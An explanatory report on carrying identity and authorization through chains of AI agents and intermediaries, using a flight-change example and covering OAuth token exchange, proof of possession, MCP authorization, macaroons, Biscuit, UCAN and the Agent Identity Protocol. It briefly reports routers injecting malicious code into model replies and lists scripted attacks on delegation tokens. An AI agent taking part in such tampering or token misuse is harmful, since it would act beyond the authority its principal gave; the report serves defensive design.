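# How AI agents' requests can carry proof of identity and authority through intermediaries

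## The problem: a request that passes through several companies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or booking a hotel, and other software carries them out. Most useful actions involve somebody else's computers, so an agent working for a person sends many requests to companies, and each company has to decide whether to do what the agent asks. Banks and airlines have made this decision about requests from ordinary apps for years. It is harder with agents, partly because an agent chooses its own steps from a loosely worded instruction, and partly because its request often passes through several businesses, any of which can misread or change it. The last company has to work out who is asking, and on whose authority, from whatever reaches it.

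A traveller, Ana, tells an assistant on her phone to move her Thursday flight to Friday and to pay at most $300. The company behind the assistant (the platform) sends her words to a language model through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured instruction that names a function and its inputs. Here the function changes a booking, and the inputs are the booking, the new date and the maximum price. The tool call returns through the same router, and the platform hands the task to another company's booking agent, which picks a Friday flight. The booking agent isn't directly connected to the airline, so it sends the request through the gateway of a tool provider, a company that maintains connections to many airlines. The airline receives a request to change a booking and charge $280.

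Ana is the principal, the person or organization an agent acts for. The platform and the booking company are operators, since each runs an agent and controls its software and keys. Every company or system that handles the request between Ana and the airline is an intermediary, or hop. The airline is the relying service, which receives the request and must decide whether to act on it.

The airline sees only a connection from the gateway, a credential that belongs to the tool provider or the booking company, a booking reference, Ana's surname, the new flight and a card charge. It does not see her original instruction. Unless somebody along the way copied her $300 limit into the request, a request for $450 would look just as valid to the airline.

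| Party | Knows at first hand | Has from others | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | What she asked for, and her limit | The assistant's report of the result | Which companies handled the request |
| Platform | Which account sent the words; what it handed to the booking company | The tool call, as the router delivered it | Whether the model wrote exactly that; what the airline received |
| Router | The text it received and passed on, in both directions | Anything about Ana in that text | Whether Ana wrote it; what became of the tool call |
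| Model provider | The text that arrived and the reply its model generated | Ana's request | Who Ana is; whether the router changed anything |
| Booking company | The task it received and the flight its agent chose | Ana's name, booking reference and limit | Whether Ana asked for any of it |
| Tool provider | Which customer's credential came in; what it sent to the airline | The passenger's name | Ana's words; who stands behind its customer |
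| Airline | Its own booking record; the gateway's connection | That Ana wants the change | Her limit; who started the request |

No party knows first-hand both what Ana asked for and what the airline received. The platform is closest to Ana, the tool provider is closest to the airline, and the booking company between them chose the flight.

The router is easy to overlook because it never contacts the airline. Developers use routers to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and have a fallback, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The router checks the caller's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. Its connections to the platform and to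 the provider are encrypted separately, so the router holds the prompt and the tool call in readable form. The platform cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers and found nine injecting malicious code. The sample consisted of 400 free services from public communities and 28 services from online marketplaces and storefronts, so the rate is a poor guide to the router that a large platform would choose. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses from 20 relays. Four of the relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. Outright tampering is probably uncommon among services chosen with some care. But a bug can also turn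 $300 into $900, and Wu and colleagues point out that with several intermediaries, the final response may show that there was a fault but not who caused it.

### Four separate questions

The airline really wants to know whether to change the booking. To decide that, it needs answers to four questions:

1. Which software is calling?
2. Who operates that software?
3. For whom does it act?
4. Did that person authorize this act?

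When Ana used the airline's own app, one login more or less settled all of them. The airline owned and operated the software, the login identified Ana, and her tap on "confirm" authorized the change at the price on the screen. With an agent, the party choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the system holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources.

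If the booking software is open source, a thief can run the same program, so recognizing the software does not tell the airline who is operating it. The airline may have dealt with the booking company for years, but that company acts for thousands of travellers, so knowing the company does not identify Ana. Surapani and colleagues also describe this case, in which a service trusts a platform but does not know the human behind the request. Even if the airline is certain that the agent works for Ana, she has not authorized it to make a $450 charge.

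The airline might also receive valid proof that Ana approved a change to Friday from a party that had copied the proof. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an experimental study of chains in which agents call other agents, makes the general point that valid evidence of authorization, passed down a chain, does not authenticate the request that carries it. Each handover is a new request, and the intermediary becomes the direct caller of the next party, so the airline's caller is the gateway regardless of what Ana did at the start.

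Standards bodies are still working on this problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list identification, authorization, delegation and logging as separate areas of work in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also ask the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The first phase of the work covers agents inside enterprises, where one organization can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, and Ana's assistant is external to the airline.

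### What signatures, certificates and tokens establish

NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity defines authentication, roughly, as proving control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. Authorization is the decision to grant access. The platform authenticates Ana when she logs in to the assistant. Each later party authenticates the one before it, not Ana: the booking company authenticates the platform, the gateway authenticates the booking company, and the airline authenticates the gateway. The airline then makes an authorization decision when it lets the request change Ana's booking.

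A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a message, the owner's software computes a short digest of it and runs the digest and the private key through a signing algorithm. Only the holder of the private key can produce the resulting signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains. Suppose the platform signs the line "Ana asks to move this booking to Friday, limit $300". If that signed line reaches the airline, the airline can verify that the platform signed it and that nobody changed the limit to $900 on the way.

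The airline cannot establish that the platform's signed line is true, because the platform may have misunderstood Ana or made her up. A signature also does not protect against replay, in which somebody captures a valid message and sends it again. Another problem is that intermediaries in chains like Ana's have good reasons to rewrite what they receive. The booking agent has to turn "Friday" into a particular flight, and the gateway has to put the request into the airline's format. A signature over the old text does not match the new text. So the platform's signed line helps the airline only if every later intermediary passes it along unchanged with the rewritten request, and the airline must then judge whether the two agree.

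This works only if the airline knows whose public key it is using. A certificate ties the key to the platform's name. It is a document signed by a certificate authority, an organization that verifies who holds a key. TLS, the encryption on ordinary web connections, also uses certificates, but it protects one link at a time and usually authenticates only the receiving end. The gateway can therefore confirm that it has reached the real airline, but the airline needs some other credential to identify the gateway.

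Often that credential is an access token, a data object that a service accepts as proof of permission. In OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use your account, Ana would approve the request on the airline's login page. The airline's authorization server would then issue a token to the booking agent, which would show it instead of her password. Many access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a key. If the booking agent sends a bearer token through the gateway, the gateway can use it too, and so can anyone who finds a copy in the gateway's logs.

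Tokens and passwords can represent Ana in two ways. Under delegation, an agent acts with her permission but remains visible as a separate party, and the airline's record names both of them. Under impersonation, the agent uses Ana's credentials and the airline cannot tell the two apart. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues write in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that an impersonator is "indistinguishable from B in that context", where B is the person it stands in for. They also count a limited token as impersonation if it names only B, so narrowing an agent's permissions does not by itself make the agent visible. The difference matters most after something has gone wrong, but services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own, South (2025) reports in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation.

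### Present practice

The quickest way for Ana to get her flight changed today is to give the assistant her airline password. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post on how early agent deployments repeat old security mistakes, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that handing personal and work credentials to agents has become "a common pattern". To the airline, the assistant's login looks like Ana's. If she later disputes the charge, neither she nor the airline can prove whether she or the assistant made the change. The same problem arises when an agent runs on her laptop under her own user account. Companies that serve consumers have a harder time solving this than employers do, because they have little control over what identity a stranger's agent carries.

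Between companies, the usual shortcut is a static API key, a secret string that a service issues to a customer's software and that stays valid until someone replaces it. The gateway may well hold one from the airline. NIST says that such keys, like long-lived bearer tokens, "do not prove identity". Any person or program that obtains one can use it, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. When a request arrives with a valid key, the airline can show only that the caller had the tool provider's key, not that the tool provider made the call, let alone that Ana was behind it.

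Keys also tend to give access to everything. A gateway that can move Ana's booking can probably also cancel it or move somebody else's. Access tokens can be narrower, but the labels that describe their permissions are coarse. For example, Surapani and colleagues describe a permission to send email that does not record the recipient or the task. An airline's equivalent, a permission to change bookings, would not record "Friday" or "$300". The airline could prove that the request fell within the permission, but not that it matched what Ana wanted. This gap is wider with agents than with apps, because agents may pursue a goal in ways that nobody had in mind when granting the access.

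Ana's phone could show her the new flight and the price and wait for her to tap to approve them. This might work well for a single flight change, but an agent can make far more requests than a person can review. South describes a marketing analyst whose one instruction to shift an advertising budget turns into hundreds of separate calls within seconds, and nobody reads hundreds of prompts. NIST calls the result consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. A record of Ana's tap proves that someone pressed a button on her device, but after enough prompts it proves little about whether she looked at the price. This matters because the tap may be the only evidence in the chain that comes from the principal herself.

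The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry but includes no counts, so it does not establish how common each habit is. It also argues that much of the solution already exists in short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens and in tokens that work only for the holder of a particular key. That seems right inside one company. South agrees that existing login standards serve agents well within a single trust domain (a set of systems under common control), but finds that they may fall short when a task crosses domains. Ana's request crosses several. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, considered a user who authorizes an agent, which delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third. It concluded in April that no production system could identify who had authorized the final action.

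### Five approaches

Five approaches try to supply what is missing.

- Login standards could be extended so that an authorization server issues a fresh token at each step, with both Ana and the agent acting for her named in it.
- Tokens of another design allow attenuation, which means that the booking company could pass on a narrower permission, good for one booking and $300, that the gateway could not widen; *AIP* (2026), which proposes such a token, objects to OAuth's reliance on central servers.
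- Ana could sign the transaction herself, as in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which according to *Provable Authority* (2026) ties the user's signed approval to the exact contents of a purchase.
- The airline could concentrate on identifying the agent and its operator, so that it knows which company to hold responsible even if it learns nothing about Ana.
- Each carrier of the request could sign an attestation, a statement of what it knows, and grade how much it knows, as telephone companies do for caller ID with the levels A, B and C.

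People who favour one or another of these disagree about whether companies will grade themselves honestly when a high grade gets their traffic through, and about who would catch and punish the ones that don't. They also disagree about how much valid credentials help when someone has misled the agent into making a wrong request.

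## Extending login standards: tokens reissued at each step

Many of the people who maintain today's login systems think OAuth should be extended rather than replaced to solve Ana's problem. NIST's identity team takes this view, as does the OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one website accept a login from another. Much of the technical work happens in two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core standards. One maintains OAuth, and the other, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), works on how programs identify themselves to each other.

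The argument for extending OAuth is that an agent calling an airline is technically a client application like any other. OAuth has dealt with client applications for more than a decade, and engineers have learned, often from break-ins, how tokens leak, how to cancel them and how to stop a token meant for one service from working at another. The designers of a new scheme would have to learn all this again. South also warns in the OpenID Foundation's white paper that vendors may each build their own identity system for agents. The airline would then need a separate integration for every vendor, and each system would have its own weaknesses.

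NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. It is also still improving the older parts of the system. In September, it finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

Supporters acknowledge that not everything is ready. In a March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described identity infrastructure as "still maturing in its use and deployment" and pointed to a mismatch between what people and agents expect of it and what companies have implemented. Booth and colleagues asked industry which standards exist and how they might need to change. NIST's own list includes OAuth, OpenID Connect and several other standards that companies already use for ordinary software, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

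### Ana's request, one exchange at a time

The main tool for chains is OAuth token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020. A company that has received a token sends it to an authorization server and gets back a different token suited to the next company. Suppose for now that every company in Ana's chain trusts one authorization server, login.example, and that Ana has an account there.

1. Ana logs in and approves the platform's request. The server gives the platform a token for calling the booking company.
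2. The platform sends the booking company the task and the token.
3. The booking company wants to call the gateway, so it asks the server for an exchange and sends two tokens. The *subject token* represents the person on whose behalf it is asking, and here it is the token naming Ana that the platform has just sent. The *actor token* represents the party that will use the new token, which is the booking company. The request also gives the gateway's address as the place of use.
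4. The server authenticates the booking company, checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.
5. The gateway does the same before it calls the airline.

The tokens are often JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short signed texts made of labelled fields, or claims. The booking company would present something like this to the gateway:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://gateway.example",
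  "exp": 1796428860,
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "change_booking",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://booking.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://platform.example" }
  }
}
```

A moment later the gateway would present this to the airline:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "exp": 1796428865,
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "change_booking",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://gateway.example",
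    "act": {
      "sub": "https://booking.example",
      "act": { "sub": "https://platform.example" }
    }
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the server that signed the token, the audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept it, and `exp` is the time it expires. The subject (`sub`) is Ana in both tokens, but the audience, expiry and `act` claim (short for "actor") change. The outermost entry in `act` is the party now using the token, and each exchange moves the earlier parties one level deeper. The airline therefore receives one signed token containing Ana's name, the gateway's name and a history of how the request got there.

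Jones and colleagues intended delegation to work this way, but their standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both Ana and an agent. In their impersonation example, the client sends a subject token but no actor token, and the new token names only the user. A worse problem arises if the server doesn't authenticate the companies requesting exchanges, because anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

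In principle, Ana can restrict the exchanges in advance. Her token may carry a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to become the actor, and the server can then refuse anyone else. This would work well if she knew which booking company the platform would pick, but she usually doesn't.

If she withdraws her approval after the gateway has made its exchange, the gateway's new token may keep working until it expires, because the exchange doesn't tie it to the old one. Jones and colleagues say that passing cancellations on may be desirable, but they leave it to each implementation. The practical remedy is to issue tokens with short lifetimes, and one of their example tokens lasts only a minute.

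The `scope` claim in both tokens, "change_booking", is still too coarse to specify Friday or the $300 maximum. A client that requests one token for several services is also requesting every listed permission at each service. A booking agent that asks for one token to read hotel reservations and change flights is therefore also asking to change hotel reservations. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that replaces the label with a structured description. With it, Ana's token could include the booking reference, the new date and the maximum price. The airline and the authorization server would have to agree on what those fields mean, and every exchange would have to preserve them.

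### Why the earlier actors do not count

The standard requires a service, here the airline, to consider only the second token's top-level claims and current actor when deciding whether to grant access, even though the token appears to give a full account of the chain. Earlier actors, Jones and colleagues write, are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions."

So the airline may base its decision on the request being for Ana and coming from the gateway. It may log the booking company and the platform, and look them up if Ana complains. But if the airline has had trouble with this booking company and wants to refuse its requests, under the rule it shouldn't do so by checking the nested actors. It would have to persuade the authorization server to refuse the exchange.

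The standard doesn't explain the rule, but one fairly good reason is that the authorization server has already decided, at each exchange, whether one party could hand over to the next, and the airline relies on that decision. The nested entries would also be weak evidence. Each one only identifies a party. Expiry times and audiences have no meaning inside an `act` claim, and the company it names doesn't have to sign it. The booking company, for example, appears in the airline's token because login.example wrote it there.

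Even as a historical record, the nest has gaps. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token, so one server might describe an agent in a form that the next cannot interpret. McGuinness proposes a common structure that includes a machine-readable claim classifying the actor. It is an individual's proposal to the IETF, and the April version expired on November 1.

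### What the neighbouring standards add

Token exchange assumes that the booking company can prove who it is when it asks for a new token. It could use an API key, but SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids some of the weaknesses of API keys. SPIFFE gives each running program a name, such as spiffe://booking.example/flight-agent, and a short-lived certificate or token that proves it. The company's own infrastructure issues this credential after checking which program is asking, so developers don't have to paste a secret into a configuration file. The first part of the name identifies the domain that issued it, so SPIFFE helps with two of the airline's questions, which software is calling and who operates it. It doesn't help the airline check what Ana asked for, because the program's name is the same whether it is following her instruction or has misread it.

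SPIFFE is already in use, and NIST counts it among the foundations that are "already here". It works most easily inside one company, because outsiders need that company's verification keys to check its programs' credentials. The WIMSE group is extending the idea to programs spread across several systems. Gateways often end one encrypted connection and start another, which destroys any proof of identity tied to the first, so WIMSE's drafts attach the proof to the message itself. NIST described WIMSE in August as an emerging standard.

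Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF finished in 2023, deals with stolen tokens. The booking agent's software creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The agent then sends a small signed proof with every request, covering the request's type, destination address and time. A thief who finds the token in the gateway's logs can't use it without the private key. NIST says this can mitigate many kinds of token theft.

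DPoP's proof does not cover the body of the request, though, and in Ana's case the new flight and the price would probably be in the body. Software could change $280 to $450 before the request reached the airline, and the proof would still be valid. In a chain of exchanges, the airline also receives only the gateway's proof, which shows that the gateway held the right key but not whether the booking company did.

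Transaction Tokens keep details fixed once a request is inside a company. When Ana's change arrives, the airline's entry point would swap the incoming access token for a very short-lived internal one containing her identity and the details of the change. The seat, payment and email systems would all receive those same details. If a fault turned $280 into $450 on the way to the payment system, that system could compare the amount with the token and refuse the request. The protection starts only when the request reaches the airline, so any detail that was already wrong would be copied into the signed token. NIST envisions a broader use, in which these tokens carry authorization along chains of agents and narrow it at each handover. In August, it described the specification as still "looking at ways" to do this.

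The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant connects applications that belong to different companies but serve the same employer. For example, Ana is travelling for work, and her employer runs a login service that both her assistant and a corporate travel site accept. The assistant presents evidence of her login to that service and receives a signed statement addressed to the travel site's authorization server. That server checks the statement and issues its own access token. Ana sees no extra consent screen because her employer has already decided whether the two applications may connect. NIST classes the grant, like WIMSE, as emerging. It suits companies well, but not travellers on holiday, who have no employer login service linking the two applications.

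The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an example of how agent software combines these pieces. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as a common way to connect language models to tools and data, and the tool provider's gateway could well be an MCP server. Its first version had no authentication. South reports that by October 2025 its developers had chosen OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of OAuth with stricter security requirements.

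The November 2025 version of MCP's authorization rules requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it. If the server calls another service, it must obtain a separate token and must not pass along the one it received. If the gateway forwarded Ana's token, the airline might mistake the gateway for the booking agent, and a token stolen from one server might work at several others.

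The rule prevents the gateway from simply forwarding the token it received, so it needs a new one for the airline. Token exchange could supply one that still names Ana. But when South wrote, standards did not yet fully specify how an MCP server should authenticate to the next service on the agent's behalf, and developers often relied on custom code. A gateway that uses its own API key for the airline also follows the rule, but its request no longer identifies Ana.

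### A credential made of three tokens

In token exchange, the authorization server records Ana's delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that she sign it herself. Tobin South is also the lead editor of the OpenID Foundation's white paper, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of the approach.

In this design, Ana logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities. She registers her agent there and then issues a token that authorizes it. The airline would receive three linked tokens.

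| Token | Where it comes from | What it contains | What the airline checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider signs it when Ana logs in | Information about Ana, as in an ordinary login | That it is valid and comes from a provider the airline trusts |
| Agent-ID token | It follows from registering the agent with the provider | An identifier for the agent, and possibly its abilities, limits and links to other AI systems | That it was properly issued and describes the agent that is calling |
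| Delegation token | Ana signs it | References to the other two tokens, the limits on the task, and an expiry time or an address for checking cancellation | Ana's signature, that the references match, that it is still valid, and that the request is within the limits |

The references prevent anyone from pairing Ana's ID token with a different agent. They can be digests, so replacing either token would break the match. The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where the airline can log what happened.

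South and colleagues use a hypothetical medical portal to show why an agent needs its own token. An agent that can only read text logs in with a physician's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do whatever a physician can. The agent can't process a video assessment in the patient's file, so it bases its diagnosis on the text, and everyone overlooks its standard caveat. If the portal had received information about the limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the video. The example is useful because the failure involves no dishonesty and the agent stays within its permissions.

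Writing the limits is harder than signing them. South and colleagues don't trust a language model to enforce instructions like "don't touch anything sensitive", because their meaning depends on context. They would have a model translate Ana's instruction into formal rules, which she reviews before they take effect. They also prefer rules about resources to rules about tasks, because it is easier to list the bookings an agent may open than everything it may do with them. Restricting the agent to one booking protects Ana's other trips, but "Friday, at most $300" is a condition on the task, and someone still has to write it in terms the airline can process.

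The paper describes a design and some use cases but reports no trial, and it leaves the accuracy of the translation to future work. It also suggests that a vendor could register an agent automatically in the background when a user creates it. That would be convenient, but if the vendor's software also creates Ana's signature in the background, the airline has evidence of what the platform did and much weaker evidence that Ana read the limits.

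The design works best for one user and one agent. Ana might register the assistant on her phone, but the agent that chose the flight belongs to the booking company, and she has probably never heard of it. The airline would also need a delegation from her assistant to the booking agent, which the three tokens above do not include.

### A company with no prior agreement

Everything above relies on login.example, an issuer that the airline already trusts. Suppose instead that there is no such issuer, and that the platform, the booking company and the tool provider each run an authorization server. The airline has a contract only with the tool provider.

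If the platform's token reached the airline unchanged, the airline could perhaps find the right public key and verify the signature, but it wouldn't know whether the platform checks its users' identities or lets anybody sign up as Ana. The platform also identifies Ana by an account number, which the airline would have to match to a passenger. If it used a surname and booking reference to do this, the match would be only as reliable as the party that supplied them.

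More likely, the tool provider's server exchanges the token for one that the airline recognizes. The tool provider's signature now covers the whole nest. The airline could receive the same token whether Ana asked for the change and every company recorded it faithfully, the booking company reused a valid token of hers for a change she never requested, or a fault in the tool provider's server inserted a booking company that had never called. The airline has only the last issuer's account of the earlier hops, with no proof from the companies that were there.

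A commenter from Hushmesh made a similar objection under NIST's August post, arguing that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organization that runs it, including those of its administrators and key management. When agents from several organizations work together, the service at the end has to trust all of those organizations' arrangements. Hushmesh has an interest in the matter, since it has been working on an alternative, but the argument seems right because each added hop adds another server whose mistakes the airline cannot detect.

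The IETF OAuth group's work on identity chaining across domains partly addresses this problem. The tool provider's authorization server issues a signed grant addressed to the airline's authorization server, instead of a token for the booking system. The airline's server checks the grant, applies the airline's rules and issues its own access token. This is an improvement because the airline decides which outside issuers to accept and how much each may do, and its booking system only has to recognize tokens from its own server. But the two servers must already trust each other, and the airline's server still relies on the tool provider's account of the earlier hops.

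Pairwise agreements also add up quickly. A hundred platforms and two hundred airlines would need 20,000 of them. Shared login services and large tool providers reduce the number, but make more requests depend on a few issuers.

Another response to the objection is to include evidence from earlier hops in the token exchange. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the current standard has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a delegation path. They propose six profiles, some for "declared" chains and some for "verified" ones. The declared profiles differ in how much of the chain they disclose, which matters commercially because a booking company may not want every airline to see its suppliers. McGuinness proposes extending proof of possession to earlier actors as well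 as the current one. Both proposals add what ordinary token exchange leaves out, so the objection to ordinary exchange largely stands. Neither is a finished standard, and even with a verified chain, the airline would still have to decide whether it trusts the companies in it.

NIST has so far concentrated on enterprises, where prior agreements are normal. In an August post, it promised a follow-up on principles for durable agent design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared in October. Shared principles could make it easier for two companies to connect their systems, but they can't give the airline a reason to trust an issuer it has never dealt with.

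For a consumer like Ana, the simplest way around the missing agreement is to send her to the airline's own login page. The airline then authenticates her itself and issues the first token, so it doesn't have to rely on another party's claim about who she is. South treats this kind of consent as the main mechanism for agents that use consumer services. However, it requires another login for every service an agent might need. The airline may also know very little about the software she is approving, because MCP has allowed any client to register itself with a server. South criticizes this for producing large numbers of anonymous clients. And unless the consent screen and the token include Friday and the $300 limit, the airline still learns the terms of Ana's request from the gateway.

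## Tokens that carry their own history and can only be narrowed

In another group of designs, the token carries Ana's terms, such as Friday and the $300 limit. Each company can add restrictions before passing the token on, but can't remove any it received. The airline can check the final token itself instead of relying on a login server's record of the earlier hops.

People who favour these designs think services are wrong to start by asking who is calling. An airline that does this needs a record of every booking agent, although an agent may exist for only a few seconds. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues would have the airline ask instead, "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" If the agent can show an unbroken chain of permissions leading back to somebody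 entitled to change the booking, the airline doesn't need an account for the agent.

The draft borrows Marc Stiegler's list of what people can do when they share things offline: share at once, share only part of a permission, let the recipient share it further, combine permissions from several sources, take one back, know who is responsible for each, and do all this between organizations that don't trust each other. Token exchange covers some of the list, but *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that it needs a network request at every handover. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, users of systems that allow only one handover get around the limit by pasting their own tokens into an agent's prompt, and then nobody can cut off the agent without also cutting off the user.

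### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known token of this kind. The token relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string of bits. The same key and message always give the same string. Someone without the key can't produce the string or work out the key from it.

To make a macaroon, the airline picks a secret root key K and an identifier, and computes a signature, HMAC(K, identifier). The trick is in how a holder adds a restriction, or caveat. The holder uses the current signature as the key, computes HMAC(current signature, restriction), and replaces the old signature with the result. For Ana, the airline could do this four times at the consent screen:

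```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 4821")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only: change booking QX7P2M")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "price <= 300 USD")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-12-05 23:59 UTC")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "airline = Example Air")
```

The platform receives the identifier, the four restrictions as readable text, and s4. It never receives K or the signatures from s0 to s3. When a request arrives with the token, the airline looks up K, recomputes the chain of signatures from the text, compares the final signature with the one in the token, and checks the request against every restriction.

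Suppose the gateway tries to charge $450. If it deletes the price line, it needs a new final signature for the remaining lines. It could compute that signature only from s1 or something earlier, and it can't work backward from s4 to s1. Changing 300 to 450 fails for the same reason. The gateway can add a line allowing prices up to $450, but the airline requires every restriction to hold, so the $300 limit still applies.

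The holder of a token can add a restriction using only the latest signature. Once the booking agent has chosen a flight, it can compute s5 = HMAC(s4, "new flight = EX412, 11 December") and give the gateway the longer token with s5 in place of s4. The gateway can then request only that flight. This narrowing is called attenuation, and the booking company can do it without contacting the airline.

A restriction binds only the companies that receive the token after somebody adds it. The booking company still has its own copy with s4, so it can choose a different flight. If the airline had issued a token for all of Ana's bookings and left the platform to add the $300 limit, the platform could have forgotten to add it. The airline also can't tell from the chain who wrote each line. A macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief who finds s5 in the gateway's logs can use it, but only for that flight,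 at that price, on that day.

Macaroons can also require proof from somebody else, such as a login service confirming that Ana is still logged in. Whoever adds this requirement picks a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies in the macaroon, one for the login service to decrypt and one for the airline. The login service checks that Ana is logged in, then uses its copy of the key to create a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a few seconds. The airline verifies the second macaroon with its own copy of the key and needs no direct relationship with the login service.

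### Letting other companies check the chain

The airline needs K to verify a macaroon, and anyone with K can also forge one. Without K, the booking company can read the restrictions but can't tell whether the token is genuine before it starts searching for flights. Unless the airline shares K, a partner airline can't verify the token either, which makes the "Example Air" line redundant. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and outline a version with public keys, but in their tests an HMAC took about 3 microseconds and an RSA signature, then the usual kind of public-key signature, took 458 microseconds.

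Biscuit, a later design, uses public keys, so a company can verify a token without being able to forge one. The issuer signs the first block, which contains the public half of a throwaway key pair, and the private half travels with the token. To narrow the permission, the holder signs a new block with that private key, creates another pair for the next holder and destroys the used key. As with macaroons, a request must pass every check in every block. A holder can seal the token so that nobody can add to it.

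The booking company, the gateway and the airline can now all verify the chain, and the issuer no longer has to be the company that receives the request. The line naming the airline also becomes useful, because without it another airline that trusts the same issuer might accept the token. But throwaway keys don't identify the companies that used them.

UCAN, short for User Controlled Authorization Networks, identifies every party. Each handover is a separate signed statement, and the platform's statement for the booking company might look like this, leaving out a random value that makes it unique:

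```json
{
  "iss": "did:web:platform.example",
  "aud": "did:web:booking.example",
  "sub": "did:web:airline.example",
  "cmd": "/booking/change",
  "pol": [["==", ".booking", "QX7P2M"], ["<=", ".price", 300]],
  "exp": 1796515140
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) passes the permission on, the audience (`aud`) receives it, and the subject (`sub`) is the party whose resource is being accessed. The airline controls the booking, so the chain starts with a statement from the airline to Ana and continues through the platform and the booking company to the gateway. The airline checks that each recipient signed the next statement, that no statement has expired and that the request satisfies every policy. The gateway also signs the request, so a thief would need the gateway's private key as well as the statements. This is much closer to what the airline wants, but every company and Ana's phone must have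 a key and keep it safe.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

In March, Sunil Prakash of the Indian School of Business proposed the Agent Identity Protocol in *AIP*. The protocol uses an ordinary signed token for a single hop and a Biscuit for longer chains. The Biscuit's first block identifies the person or system that started the chain and sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. Each later block names who hands over authority and who receives it, narrows the permission and must state a purpose. In Prakash's example, an agent with a $5.00 budget gives another agent $0.50 for searching and browsing, and that agent gives a short-lived helper $0.10 for searching only. The last agent can add a signed report of its results and costs, which by default nobody else checks.

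In the paper, each agent signs its block with its own key. But in the paper's walkthrough, the receiving service looks up only the public key for the first block, and the keys Biscuit uses for narrowing a token are throwaway. So it isn't clear how the airline would know that the booking company wrote the block with its name on it.

The protocol adds little data or delay. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five takes 0.45 milliseconds in one implementation and 0.75 in the other. In a live deployment where one agent passed a task to another, with real calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. That figure is an average of ten runs on one machine, and the test included no traffic between data centres and no comparison with a working OAuth server. Even if the true delay were ten times longer, Ana wouldn't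 notice it.

Prakash also ran 600 attacks, and the protocol rejected them all. They were six scripted attacks, each run 100 times:

| What the attack did | Did an ordinary signed token stop it? |
|---|---|
| Used an email tool when the token allowed only searching | Yes |
| Handed over a second time when the limit was one | No |
| Presented a token that had expired a minute earlier | Yes |
| Presented a token signed with an unrelated key | Yes |
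| Left the purpose field empty | No |
| Changed a character in the token | Yes |

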